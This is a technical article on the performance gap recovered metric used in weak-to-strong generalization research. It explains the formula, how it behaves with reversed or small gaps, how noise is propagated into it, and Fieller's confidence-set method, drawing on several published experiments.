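# Performance Gap Recovered as a Measure of Weak-to-Strong Generalization

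## What performance gap recovered measures

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is a score for experiments in which a capable AI model learns a task from the answers of a less capable one. It places the capable model's result between the less capable model's performance and the performance the capable model reaches when trained on correct answers. A score of 0 means the capable model did no better than the less capable one, and a score of 1 means it did as well as it does when trained on correct answers. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI defined the measure in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* in December 2023.

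Researchers train a strong model on a weaker model's answers, even when correct answers are available, to study a problem with how companies train chatbots. People rate a model's outputs, and further training reinforces the ones they rated highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good output from bad. Burns and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code, which no human rater could reliably judge. They wanted to know how a model would turn out if its supervisors understood less than it did, but found this hard to study directly, so they used a small model in place of the human. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) also uses the weak model to represent people and the strong model to represent the systems that people may one day have to oversee.

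The strong model could learn to reproduce its teacher's mistakes, since the training rewards it for matching the teacher's answers. But a large model has usually learned a good deal about a task from pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text. Even faulty answers might then be enough to show it which task to perform, and it could do that task better than its teacher. PGR measures the extent of this improvement over the teacher in a given experiment.

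### The three training runs

Every experiment needs a task with known correct answers, called the ground truth, and three rounds of fine-tuning, which is further training of a pretrained model on a specific task. Burns and colleagues worked mostly with 22 public language datasets, which they converted into yes-or-no questions. For example, they paired a science quiz question with one candidate answer, and the model had to judge whether the answer was right. The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest.

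They split each dataset in half, keeping related items, such as two questions about the same passage, in the same half.

1. A small model trains on the first half with correct labels. This is the *weak supervisor*. It then answers the questions in the second half, which it has never seen, and those answers are the *weak labels*, errors included.
2. A large model trains on the second half with the weak labels. This is the *strong student*. It gets no correct labels at all.
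3. A fresh copy of the same large model trains on correct labels. This is the *strong ceiling*.

The supervisor has to produce the weak labels on questions it wasn't trained on. A model usually does better on examples it has trained on, so if the supervisor labelled its own half of the data, it would look more competent than it is, and the student's labels would contain fewer mistakes. On the language tasks, the weak labels are also "soft", meaning that the supervisor gives a probability, such as 0.8 for yes, and the student is trained to match it.

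Which half of the data the ceiling trains on matters less, but it still affects the score, because the same student gets a different PGR when measured against a different ceiling. In OpenAI's released script, as quoted in a walkthrough on Tencent Cloud, the ceiling trains on the second half, so the student and ceiling train on the same questions with different labels. The developers caution in the notes to that code, OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), that its settings are not exactly those of the paper.

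The experimenters then test all three models on the same questions, none of which were used in training, and score the answers against the ground truth. The student's score therefore depends on how often it is correct, regardless of whether it agrees with its supervisor. On the language tasks, the test set has equal numbers of yes and no answers, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

The other two tasks in the paper follow the same plan. In the chess task, the model must find the first move of a puzzle's solution. The supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles, the student trained on another 50,000, and the test set had 5,000. In the reward modelling task, the model predicts which of two chatbot answers a person preferred. The supervisor trained on half of the available comparisons and labelled the other half.

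### The formula

Write W for the test performance of the weak supervisor, S for that of the strong student and C for that of the strong ceiling. Then

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

The denominator, C − W, is the *gap*, which is how much the student would have outperformed its supervisor if it had learned from perfect labels. The numerator is how much it actually outperformed its supervisor.

Suppose that W = 70%, S = 80% and C = 90%. The gap is 20 points and the student gained 10 of them, so PGR is 10/20 = 0.5, which many papers write as 50%. On a test of 1,000 questions, the supervisor gets 700 right, the student 800 and the ceiling 900. The student's 100 extra correct answers are a net figure. Its score would be the same if it corrected 100 of the supervisor's errors and made no new ones, or if it corrected 150 and missed 50 questions that the supervisor got right.

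If S equals W, PGR is 0. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with openly available models, points out that a student which "succeeds" in copying its supervisor, including its mistakes, scores exactly 0. Most machine learning treats close agreement with the training labels on fresh examples as the whole aim, but here it counts as failure. Burns and colleagues expect that a student trained naively on unlimited data would copy its supervisor in this way. A student can also score 0 without copying its supervisor, by making as many mistakes on quite different questions.

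If S equals C, PGR is 1, but the student can still make mistakes. In the example above, a student with a PGR of 1 would get 100 of every 1,000 questions wrong, because the same model trained on correct labels gets that many wrong. Neither end of the scale depends on what the strong model could do before this training, which matters when deciding what a positive score is evidence of.

W, S and C need not be accuracies. EleutherAI used ROC AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen "yes" example a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" example. Multiplying all three numbers by the same nonzero constant, or adding the same constant to each, doesn't change PGR. For example, with error rates in place of accuracies, the running example becomes (20 − 30) / (10 − 30), which is still 0.5. Switching from accuracy to ROC AUC doesn't rescale the numbers in this way, so the two measures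 can give different PGRs for the same three models.

### Why a fraction and not an accuracy

PGR is more relevant than the student's accuracy or its improvement over the supervisor if the question is how much of its ability the strong model can show despite bad labels. Suppose that W = 88%, S = 91% and C = 92% on an easy task, and W = 60%, S = 66% and C = 84% on a hard one. The student is more accurate on the easy task, but so is every model. Its improvement over the supervisor is larger on the hard task, at 6 points against 3. However, the student gained 3 of the 4 points available on the easy task, a PGR of 0.75, and only 6 of the 24 available on the hard one, a PGR of 0.25.

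The same thing happens with real models. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) fine-tuned the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen-14B on labels from two different supervisors: GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and the more capable Qwen-1.8B. The comparison here uses three of their results with plain fine-tuning, on science questions (SciQ) and reading comprehension (CosmosQA). The gain and the gap are differences between the accuracies they reported.

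| Task and supervisor | W | S | C | Gain (S − W) | Gap (C − W) | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ, GPT-2 | 64.70% | 77.90% | 93.40% | 13.20 | 28.70 | 46% |
| SciQ, Qwen-1.8B | 83.80% | 88.10% | 93.40% | 4.30 | 9.60 | 45% |
| CosmosQA, GPT-2 | 67.17% | 71.99% | 89.72% | 4.82 | 22.55 | 21% |

On SciQ, the student with the GPT-2 supervisor gained three times as many points as the student with the better supervisor, but its performance gap was also three times as large, so the two recovered almost the same share. In the last two rows, the gains are within about half a point of each other, but one PGR is more than double the other.

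Dividing by the gap hides how accurate the student is. The two SciQ students score alike on PGR, but one is right 78% of the time and the other 88%, and anyone who meant to use the model would care more about that difference than about the share recovered. The division also gives every point within the gap equal weight. In the running example, going from 70% to 80% counts as much as going from 80% to 90%, although the first step removes a third of the remaining errors and the second removes half. Equal weighting is a reasonable convention, but it doesn't follow from the data.

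### First results and current use

In 2023, Burns and colleagues tested plain fine-tuning on language tasks and found a median PGR of about 25% across the datasets with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. They then added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when those predictions contradict the weak labels, and the median rose to nearly 80%. In reward modelling, plain fine-tuning usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

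Papers over the next two and a half years mostly kept the same formula. Lang and colleagues restate it term for term, along with the three training runs. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, May 2026) uses PGR for reward models, with the same supervisor, student and ceiling and the same division of the training data into equal halves. It also reports its own measures of whether a student's advantage carries over to datasets it did not train on. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) reports a "recovery" percentage that looks like PGR but has its zero at the strong model's score before any training, so its figures are not on the same scale as ordinary PGRs.

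### The labels that the experimenter holds

Experimenters can compute PGR only because they have the correct labels, which they use to train the supervisor and the ceiling and to mark the test. In the situation the experiment imitates, where people supervise a system whose work they can't evaluate, nobody has these labels. Burns and colleagues say so in a footnote, and Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) repeat the point in the conference version, where they allow themselves ground truth for evaluation. Without it, nobody can train the ceiling or mark the student, so S and C are both unknown.

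Researchers can therefore use PGR to compare training methods only on tasks where they know the answers. They hope that a method that does well on these tasks will also do well on tasks where they don't know the answers, but PGR can't test this. EleutherAI similarly argues that even if a strong model happens to generalise as intended, someone has to verify that it did, which takes a signal more reliable than naive human supervision.

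Having the ground-truth labels also makes it easy to let them influence training. A student often improves at first and then gets worse as it starts to fit its supervisor's errors, so it helps to stop training at the right moment. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues chose that moment by the student's agreement with weak labels on held-out examples, which a real supervisor could also do. Choosing it by ground-truth accuracy instead raised PGR by about 10 percentage points, a large gain from one decision. They call this cheating and don't count it as a method. Subtler leaks are harder to rule out. They report that they checked students against the ground truth many times while developing their methods. As a safeguard, they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets out of that work until the end.

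Burns and colleagues give two reasons why laboratory scores may overstate how well the method works, even without a leak of this kind. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think because they will have trained on so much human writing, so they may copy human errors more readily than today's large models copy the errors of small ones. Second, the strong models' pretraining text very likely contained questions much like those in some of the tests, with human-written answers. Abilities that people demonstrate in a model's training text may be easier to bring out than abilities that no person has.

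## What the formula does with unusual values

Burns and colleagues expected the student to "typically" land between its supervisor and its ceiling, and the name *performance gap recovered* suits that case. W, S and C come from three separate training runs, though, so they can fall in a different order. The formula then still gives a number, unless C equals W, but that number is no longer the fraction of a gap that the student recovered.

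### The possible orders

Three different scores can be ranked in six orders. The examples below vary S in the running example, then swap W and C and vary S again.

| Order, lowest first | W, S, C (%) | PGR | What the student did |
|---|---|---|---|
| W, S, C | 70, 80, 90 | 0.50 | Recovered half the gap |
| S, W, C | 70, 60, 90 | −0.50 | Fell below its supervisor |
| W, C, S | 70, 95, 90 | 1.25 | Beat its ceiling |
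| C, S, W | 90, 80, 70 | 0.50 | Fell below its supervisor, but beat its ceiling |
| C, W, S | 90, 95, 70 | −0.25 | Beat both |
| S, C, W | 90, 60, 70 | 1.50 | Fell below both |

Only the PGR in the top row is a fraction of the gap recovered. In the second row, the student scored 10 points below its weak supervisor, and −0.50 is that loss divided by the 20-point gap. In the third row, the student beat its ceiling, and the amount above 1 is the overshoot divided by the gap. This can happen because the ceiling is the result of another training run, not a true maximum. In both rows a higher PGR still means a better student, so PGR is usable as long as readers don't treat it as a share.

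PGR has no fixed limits. With W = 70% and C = 90%, a student that is right half the time scores −1 and a perfect one scores 1.5. If the ceiling C were 75%, the same two students would score −4 and 6.

When C equals W, the denominator is zero and PGR is undefined. When C is close to W, PGR is unstable. If W is 70% and S is 80%, a ceiling of 71% gives a PGR of 10 and a ceiling of 69% gives −10, although the student is the same and the ceilings differ by only two percentage points.

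The last three rows of the table have a *reversed gap*, where the supervisor outperforms the ceiling. Swapping W and C turns any PGR into 1 minus itself, so −0.50 becomes 1.50 and 0.50 stays the same. Every range of values therefore has two opposite meanings. The fourth row is the most misleading because 0.50 looks like an ordinary result, and a reader who sees only the PGR can't tell that the student did worse than its supervisor.

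Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that the gap reverses in a simplified mathematical setting if the strong model has had no pretraining. The ceiling, which is the strong model trained on correct labels, then scores below the weak supervisor. The correct answer in this setting depends on where an input lies along one hidden direction in a space with very many dimensions. The supervisor points roughly in that direction. The strong model starts in a random direction, which in so large a space is almost at right angles to the correct one, and on a hard enough task, training on correct labels barely turns it. The ceiling therefore stays close to chance. With pretrained models, the gap may reverse simply because the supposedly weak model is better at the task.

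### Guo and Yang's results

Guo and Yang (2024) report most of these cases in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*. They tested whether a student learns more from weak labels when training favours the reliable ones. To judge reliability, they asked the supervisor each question several times, reordering the answer options or, for maths problems, rewording the question. They then either dropped the half of the questions on which the supervisor was least consistent (filtering) or kept every question and gave more weight to the answers it repeated most often (reweighting). Because repeated asking produces extra training examples, they also ran both methods on a sample the size of the original dataset.

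They ran the usual three training runs, with the student and the ceiling trained on the same questions. They used four datasets: HellaSwag (choosing the sensible ending for a passage), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects), the commonsense part of ETHICS (judging whether someone in a short story behaved acceptably) and GSM8K (school maths problems). All the models had between 7 and 13 billion parameters, so the supervisors were much closer in size to their students than in the most extreme pairings of Burns and colleagues, and several performance gaps were small.

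These are the PGRs that Guo and Yang report for plain fine-tuning, before any filtering or reweighting.

| Supervisor and student | HellaSwag | MMLU | ETHICS | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B | 0.205 | 0.387 | −2.250 | 0.239 |
| Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B | 0.403 | 0.554 | −0.517 | 0.012 |
| Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B | −0.165 | 0.216 | −2.443 | 0.192 |
| Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B | blank | 0.314 | blank | −2.432 |

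Nine of the sixteen results lie between 0 and 1, five are negative and two are blank. In the first ETHICS result, the weak supervisor's accuracy (W) is 0.790, the student's (S) is 0.672 and the ceiling (C) is 0.842. The student scored 11.8 points below the supervisor, more than twice the 5.2-point gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. These rounded accuracies give a PGR of about −2.27; the published −2.250 presumably comes from unrounded ones.

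A very negative PGR can come from a bad student or from a small gap. In the table, Llama3-8B has almost the same PGR on ETHICS (−2.443) and GSM8K (−2.432). On ETHICS it scored 0.605, which is 18.5 points below its supervisor's 0.790. On GSM8K it scored 0.092, only 2.4 points below its supervisor's 0.116, but the gap there was a single point. Lang and colleagues report a similar shortfall on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about a passage. With the added confidence term, their student scored 2.69 points below its GPT-2 supervisor, slightly more than Llama3-8B's shortfall on GSM8K. But the gap was 25 points, so the PGR was only −10.76%, or about −0.11.

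### What the blank entries would have been

Guo and Yang left two sets of results blank because they consider PGR "invalid" when the supervisor does better than the ceiling. In both, Mistral-7B supervised Llama3-8B. The supervisor scored 0.894 against a ceiling of 0.891 on HellaSwag, and 0.894 against 0.865 on ETHICS. Mistral-7B seems to be the better model on these two datasets. When it was the strong model, its ceilings were 0.902 and 0.898, both above those of Llama3-8B after training on the same questions.

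The accuracies are in the paper, so it is easy to work out what the formula would have given.

| Student's training | HellaSwag accuracy | PGR | ETHICS accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.900 | −2.0 | 0.859 | 1.2 |
| Reweighting | 0.899 | −1.7 | 0.841 | 1.8 |
| Filtering, original data size | 0.874 | 6.7 | 0.829 | 2.2 |
| Reweighting, original data size | 0.871 | 7.7 | 0.739 | 5.3 |
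| Plain fine-tuning | 0.866 | 9.3 | 0.669 | 7.8 |

On both datasets, PGR rises as accuracy falls from the top row to the bottom. On HellaSwag, the two students that beat both the supervisor and the ceiling get negative scores, and the worst student gets more than 9. On ETHICS, every student does worse than both reference models, yet every PGR is above 1, which would normally mean that the student beat the ceiling.

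If W and C are fixed, each extra point of S changes PGR by 1/(C − W). PGR therefore ranks students in order of accuracy when C is above W, and in reverse order when C is below W.

The sizes in the HellaSwag column mean very little because the gap of 0.003 is only 15 questions on a test of 5,000. Rounding alone could put the plain student's score anywhere between about 7 and 14, and random error in the test adds more uncertainty. But the ranking is just as wrong on ETHICS, where the gap is almost ten times as large.

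Averaging PGR over datasets makes the distortion from reversed gaps worse. Filtering was more accurate than plain fine-tuning on all four datasets for this pair of models, but filling in the blanks with the values above gives filtering an average PGR of about −0.3 and plain fine-tuning about 3.7. Taking a median, as Burns and colleagues did across their language tasks, limits the influence of a huge value, but it would still rank a student that should count as a failure among the high scores.

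### Accuracy, error and other underlying scores

A line of algebra shows why shifting or rescaling all three scores leaves PGR unchanged. Replace each score x with ax + b, where a isn't zero, and the formula becomes

((aS + b) − (aW + b)) / ((aC + b) − (aW + b)) = a(S − W) / a(C − W) = (S − W) / (C − W)

The b cancels in each subtraction and the a cancels in the division, so PGR is the same whether it is computed from accuracy, error rate, or accuracy corrected for guessing on a two-choice test (twice the accuracy, minus 1). *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025), a theoretical paper, defines PGR with excess risk, which is a model's expected error beyond the lowest error possible on the task. It subtracts the student's excess risk from the supervisor's, then divides the result by the supervisor's excess risk minus the ceiling's. The lowest possible error is the same for all three models, so it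 cancels, and this PGR equals the one computed from expected error.

A curved transformation does change PGR. One common choice is log-odds, the logarithm of the number of right answers per wrong one. In the running example, the log-odds are 0.85 for the supervisor, 1.39 for the student and 2.20 for the ceiling. The student gained 0.54 out of a possible 1.35, so its PGR is 0.40, compared with 0.50 when calculated from accuracy. It is lower because log-odds gives more weight to going from 80% to 90% than to going from 70% to 80%. This weighting is defensible, since the last errors are often much harder to remove, but it is no more correct than equal weighting.

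The choice between accuracy and log-odds can change which experiment looks more successful. Suppose that W = 60%, S = 90% and C = 99% on one task, and W = 50%, S = 60% and C = 65% on another. The first task has the higher PGR when it is calculated from accuracy (0.77 vs. 0.67), but the second does when it is calculated from log-odds (0.43 vs. 0.65). Comparisons between tasks, and averages over them, therefore depend partly on a choice of scale that papers seldom discuss.

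Any transformation that gives higher accuracies higher values keeps W, S and C in the same order, so a student stays in the same row of the table of orders. It also preserves the ranking of students who share a supervisor and a ceiling.

Even this much can fail with ROC AUC, which both EleutherAI and *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) use to compute PGR. On a yes-or-no task, a model gives each example a number, and the answer counts as yes if the number is above a cut-off. Accuracy depends on the cut-off, because a lower one labels more of the yes examples correctly but also labels more of the no examples as yes. The ROC curve plots the share of yes examples labeled yes against the share of no examples labeled yes, for every possible cut-off. AUC is the area under this curve, so it doesn't depend on where the model would have put its cut-off. It is 0.5 for guessing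 and 1 if every yes example gets a higher number than every no example.

AUC can disagree with accuracy even on a test with four questions. Suppose the supervisor gives the two yes examples 0.9 and 0.6, and the two no examples 0.55 and 0.52. With a cut-off of 0.5 it answers yes to everything, so its accuracy is 50%, but it ranks both yes examples above both no examples, so its AUC is 1. The student gives the yes examples 0.9 and 0.3, and the no examples 0.4 and 0.1. It answers three of the four questions correctly and puts three of the four yes-no pairs in the right order, so its accuracy is 75% and its AUC is 0.75. The student therefore has higher accuracy than its supervisor but a lower AUC. If the ceiling also had higher accuracy than the supervisor, the PGR in accuracy would be positive. The PGR in AUC couldn't be computed in the usual way, because the supervisor's AUC is already 1 and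 the ceiling's can't be higher.

### Clipping, blanks, pooling and raw scores

The simplest way to remove unusual values is to clip them, so that anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1. Researchers who train AI to play Atari games do this with a similar ratio, the human-normalised score, which puts random play at 0 and an average human at 1. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) describes the clipped version as widely used. Clipping keeps a few games with enormous scores from dominating an average over 57 games.

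Clipping PGR would hide real differences between methods. In the first ETHICS result of Guo and Yang, filtering raised the student's accuracy from 0.672 to 0.765 and its PGR from −2.250 to −0.476. Clipping would turn both PGRs into 0, the score of a student that merely matched its supervisor, and so hide a gain of more than 9 points. The distortion is worse when the gap is reversed. On HellaSwag, the least accurate student would get a perfect 1 and the most accurate a 0, and all five ETHICS students would get a 1. Clipping would also remove the impossible-looking values that might have led a reader to notice the problem.

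Guo and Yang leave the entry blank, which is more honest, and print the accuracies next to it. But someone who skims the PGR column will miss that Llama3-8B, after plain fine-tuning, scored 22.5 points below its supervisor on ETHICS, the largest shortfall in the results, and that two students on HellaSwag beat both reference models. An average over the remaining entries covers only the tasks where the ceiling scored higher than the supervisor.

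EleutherAI left out four of its 25 datasets because the supervisor, student and ceiling all had an AUC above 0.999. This seems right, because there was almost no gap to recover. In a different experiment, which trained simple classifiers on the strong model's internal activity, it left some extremely low PGRs off a graph and noted this below it. Because the omitted points were poor results, the graph alone makes the method look better than the full results do.

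Another remedy is to pool the scores by averaging W, S and C over the datasets before taking the ratio, as *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* does. The researchers trained models to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned "Alice" and wrongly when it mentioned "Bob". They then tested whether a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, could find the correct answer in Bob's prompts. The reference points were a probe trained on Bob's answers and one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. On a dataset about book authors, both reference probes had an AUC of 0.64 after rounding, and the PGRs of the probes tested ranged from −23.80 to 5.38. For the probe that scored −23.80, averaging the PGRs from its eleven datasets gives about −2.6, while pooling gives 0.15.

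Pooling amounts to weighting each dataset's PGR by its gap, so datasets with almost no gap have almost no effect on the result. However, a few datasets with large gaps can determine the result and hide a failure on one of the others. A reversed gap gets a negative weight, which corrects the ranking if the total gap is positive. Pooling the four datasets for Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B gives filtering a PGR of −2 and plain fine-tuning about −34. This correctly ranks filtering first, but the average gap is only a fifth of a point, so only the order of the two values is meaningful.

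Reporting raw differences avoids the division. Le and colleagues report how many percentage points each student falls short of its ceiling. A training method called ANCHOR had an average shortfall of −0.11 points on the kind of data its students were trained on, so they slightly outperformed their ceilings, and the figure is too small to be mistaken for a dramatic result. Differences can also be split into parts. On other datasets, ANCHOR's students were 5.45 points behind a model trained directly on correct labels for those datasets. The weak labels accounted for only 0.23 points of this, and the change of dataset accounted for the rest. With plain fine-tuning, the weak labels accounted for 1.15 points.

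A shortfall in points doesn't show the size of the gap between supervisor and ceiling, which PGR was meant to correct for. A student 0.23 points below its ceiling has recovered nearly all of the gap if the supervisor was 10 points below the ceiling, but almost none of it if the supervisor was 0.25 points below. Reporting W, S and C alongside the PGR, as Lang and colleagues do even for their negative scores, lets readers check the order of the three values.

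## How noise grows when the gap is small

W, S and C are estimates based on a limited number of test questions and often a single training run, so repeating the experiment would give slightly different numbers. The standard error of an estimate is the typical size of this random error. For a model that answers a share p of n questions correctly, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), provided the questions are a random sample and the results are independent. At 80% on 1,000 questions, this is about 1.3 percentage points. An error of this size rarely matters in an accuracy, but PGR divides it by the gap, so its effect grows as the gap shrinks.

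### How an error in each score changes PGR

Differentiating the formula shows how much PGR moves when one score changes slightly and the other two stay fixed. Per unit of change, the effect is

- 1/(C − W) for the student's score S,
- −PGR/(C − W) for the ceiling C,
- −(1 − PGR)/(C − W) for the supervisor's score W.

In the running example (W = 70%, S = 80%, C = 90%), an extra point for the student raises PGR by 0.05, and an extra point for either the supervisor or the ceiling lowers it by 0.025. These effects sum to zero because adding the same amount to all three scores doesn't change PGR.

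When PGR is near 1, an error in C affects it about as much as an equal error in S, and an error in W hardly matters. When PGR is near 0, W matters about as much as S, and C hardly matters. When PGR is below 0 or above 1, an error in W or C can have a larger effect than an equal error in S. At a PGR of −2.43, for example, an error in W has 3.43 times the effect of an equal error in S.

If the three errors are independent, their variances (squared standard errors) add up, each multiplied by the square of its effect:

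variance of PGR ≈ [σS² + PGR²σC² + (1 − PGR)²σW²] / (C − W)²

Here σS, σC and σW are the standard errors of the three scores, and the square root of the whole expression is the standard error of PGR.

With 1,000 test questions, the standard errors in the running example are 1.45 points for W, 1.26 for S and 0.95 for C. The square root of the numerator is 1.53 points, and dividing it by the 20-point gap gives a standard error of 0.077 for PGR. The 95% confidence interval (±1.96 standard errors) runs from 0.35 to 0.65.

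Now suppose W = 70%, S = 71% and C = 72%. PGR is still 0.5, and the square root of the numerator is 1.76 points, not much larger than before. But the gap is only 2 points, so the standard error is 0.88 and the interval runs from −1.2 to 2.2. The student's accuracy could be well below its supervisor's or well above the ceiling. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of questions, so it would take about 130,000 questions to measure this PGR as precisely as the one in the running example.

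### Shared test questions

The three models normally answer the same test questions, so their errors aren't independent. If the test has, by chance, many easy questions, all three scores will be too high, and much of the error cancels when one score is subtracted from another. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calls this a "free" reduction in variance when comparing two models, and recommends reporting the standard error of the paired difference and the correlation between the models' scores.

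PGR involves three models, but the calculation is still simple. For each question, let s, c and w be 1 if the student, ceiling and supervisor got it right and 0 if they didn't. Then compute

d = s − PGR·c − (1 − PGR)·w

The standard error of PGR is the standard deviation of d, divided by √n and by the gap. This formula accounts for every correlation between the models. The table shows how much the correlations matter with 1,000 questions.

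| How the models' results are related | SE of PGR at 70/80/90 | SE of PGR at 70/71/72 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.077 | 0.88 |
| Correlation of 0.5 between each pair | 0.054 | 0.62 |
| Each better model gets right everything the worse one did, and more | 0.035 | 0.11 |

The last row is an extreme case, since a better model usually misses some questions that a worse one gets right. Testing all three models on the same questions can even make PGR noisier. When PGR is between 0 and 1, the formula compares the student's score with a weighted average of the other two models' scores. If those two models tend to miss the same questions and the student misses different ones, their errors reinforce each other in the average. This is probably uncommon with plain fine-tuning, because students pick up some of their supervisors' mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that students' rate of agreement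 with their supervisors was often higher than the supervisors' accuracy.

Errors in W and C matter much less for ranking two training methods that share a supervisor and ceiling. As long as the gap is positive, a paired test on the two students' accuracies is enough.

Test items can also be related, as when several yes-or-no items come from the same multiple-choice question. A model that misunderstands the question may get several of them wrong, so 1,000 such items contain less information than 1,000 separate questions. The usual remedy is to treat each question, with all its items, as one unit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with paraphrases of the same question. It also cites a 2026 finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

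### Variation between training runs

Even an unlimited test set wouldn't remove all the noise, because training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. A number called the seed determines these choices, and a different seed produces a slightly different model with a different true accuracy. The variance between seeds must therefore be added to σS², σC² and σW². Averaging a score over k training runs divides this part of its variance by k.

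Changing the supervisor's seed also changes the student, because the student is trained on the supervisor's labels. Repeating only the student's training misses this variation, as well as any variation in the ceiling. The most complete approach is to repeat all three training runs several times, starting with the supervisor, and measure how W, S and C vary together.

Randomness in a model's answers also adds noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measures this prediction noise separately from the noise due to the choice of questions. In comparisons of two finished models on MATH500, a set of maths problems, the prediction noise was typically more than twice the noise from the choice of questions. Averaging predictions reduces the prediction noise. In one of the paper's examples, averaging over five consecutive checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) increased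 a difference from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors.

### A published gap of 13 questions

Guo and Yang's PGR of −2.432 on GSM8K, the school maths dataset, shows how severely a small gap can magnify noise. Mistral-7B supervised Llama3-8B, and they were tested on the original GSM8K test set of 1,319 questions. The supervisor's accuracy was 0.116, the student's after plain fine-tuning was 0.092, and the ceiling was 0.126.

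If the models answered all of them, the rounded accuracies imply 153 correct answers for the supervisor, 166 for the ceiling and 121 or 122 for the student. The gap is then 13 questions, and each question that the student gets right or wrong moves PGR by 0.077. (These counts give a PGR of −2.46 or −2.38. The published value lies between the two, so the accuracies may be averages over more than one set of answers.)

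With independent errors, the standard error of the gap is 1.27 percentage points, or about 17 questions, which is more than the gap itself. A correlation of 0.5 between the supervisor's and ceiling's results would reduce it to about 12 questions. The gap would be clearly different from zero at the 95% level only if there were at most about 44 questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The result therefore gives little reason to think that the ceiling is really above the supervisor, even before adding variation between seeds.

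The variance formula gives this PGR a standard error of about 3.8. Only about 4% of the variance comes from the student, whose performance the score is supposed to measure. The accuracies are more informative, because the student is 2.4 points below its supervisor. That is about two standard errors if the errors in the two accuracies are independent, and probably more if both models answered the same questions. This is fair evidence that the student did worse than its supervisor, but there is almost no evidence that its PGR is near −2.43.

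### Why the approximation fails, and Fieller's method

The variance formula assumes that the measured gap is close to the true one. When it isn't, the measured PGR can be far from the true value. If the student's true shortfall on GSM8K is 2.4 points, a true gap of 1 point gives a PGR of −2.4, a gap of 0.1 points gives −24, and a gap of −1 point gives 2.4. The test results are compatible with all three gaps, so any symmetric interval around −2.4 describes the possible PGR values poorly.

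Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, explains that if the denominator is normally distributed, the ratio has no expected value and no variance. In the worst case, where the numerator and denominator are independent and both have a mean of zero, the average of many such ratios is no more informative than one of them. When the gap is many standard errors from zero, the lack of an expected value and variance hardly matters in practice, and the approximation works well.

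Fieller's method, published in 1940, avoids the problem by testing possible values of the ratio one at a time. Call a possible value of the true PGR λ. If it is the right one, then S − W should equal λ(C − W), apart from random error. So compute

(S − W) − λ(C − W)

and its standard error. If the result is within 1.96 standard errors of zero, keep λ; otherwise discard it. The values kept form a 95% confidence set. In practice, there is no need to try them one by one, because the limits are the solutions of a quadratic equation.

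The table compares the two methods, assuming independent errors and no variation between seeds.

| W, S, C (%) and test size | Gap in standard errors | Usual approximation | Fieller's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 80, 90; 1,000 questions | 11.5 | 0.35 to 0.65 | 0.34 to 0.65 |
| 70, 71, 72; 1,000 questions | 1.0 | −1.2 to 2.2 | every value |
| 11.6, 9.2, 12.6; 1,319 questions (GSM8K) | 0.8 | −9.8 to 5.0 | below −0.03 or above 2.1 |

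When the gap is large, Fieller's method and the usual interval agree. At 70/71/72, Fieller's method rules out no value of PGR. For GSM8K, it rules out only values from about 0 to 2.1. The gap may be positive, with a negative PGR, or reversed, with a PGR above 2, but the student is worse than its supervisor either way. The usual interval includes the whole range from 0 to 1, despite the evidence against those values, and leaves out huge values that the data can't rule out.

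Franz illustrates this with a picture from earlier work with von Luxburg. The gap is on the horizontal axis and the student's gain is on the vertical axis, so PGR is the slope of the line from the origin to the measured point. An ellipse around the point shows the uncertainty, and the slopes of the two lines from the origin that just touch the ellipse are the confidence limits. If the ellipse reaches the vertical axis, where the gap is zero, one of the lines from the origin through the ellipse is vertical, so the slope is unbounded. *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (von Luxburg and Franz, 2007) proves that this construction gives the same confidence sets as Fieller's.

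Forcing an unbounded interval to be finite can make it unreliable. Franz cites a theorem of Gleser and Hwang which shows that any method that always gives finite limits can miss the true ratio far more often than its stated error rate. The ordinary bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test questions and recalculates the ratio, is one such method. Reporting only the ratios whose intervals are finite has the same flaw, and so does dropping tasks because the measured gap is too small, unless researchers choose the tasks with a separate set of questions.

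### A test without division

Medical researchers use the same ratio in some *non-inferiority trials*. A new drug that is safer or easier to take than the standard one may be worth using even if it is slightly less effective, and these trials test whether it is effective enough. One criterion is that it keeps at least a given share of the standard drug's benefit over placebo. The placebo corresponds to the weak supervisor, the standard drug to the ceiling, and the new drug to the student.

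Mielke and Munk (2009), in *The assessment and planning of non-inferiority trials for retention of effect hypotheses*, set out a general version of this test for trials with all three groups. In the notation used here, the claim that the student recovers more than a share λ of the gap becomes

S − λC − (1 − λ)W > 0

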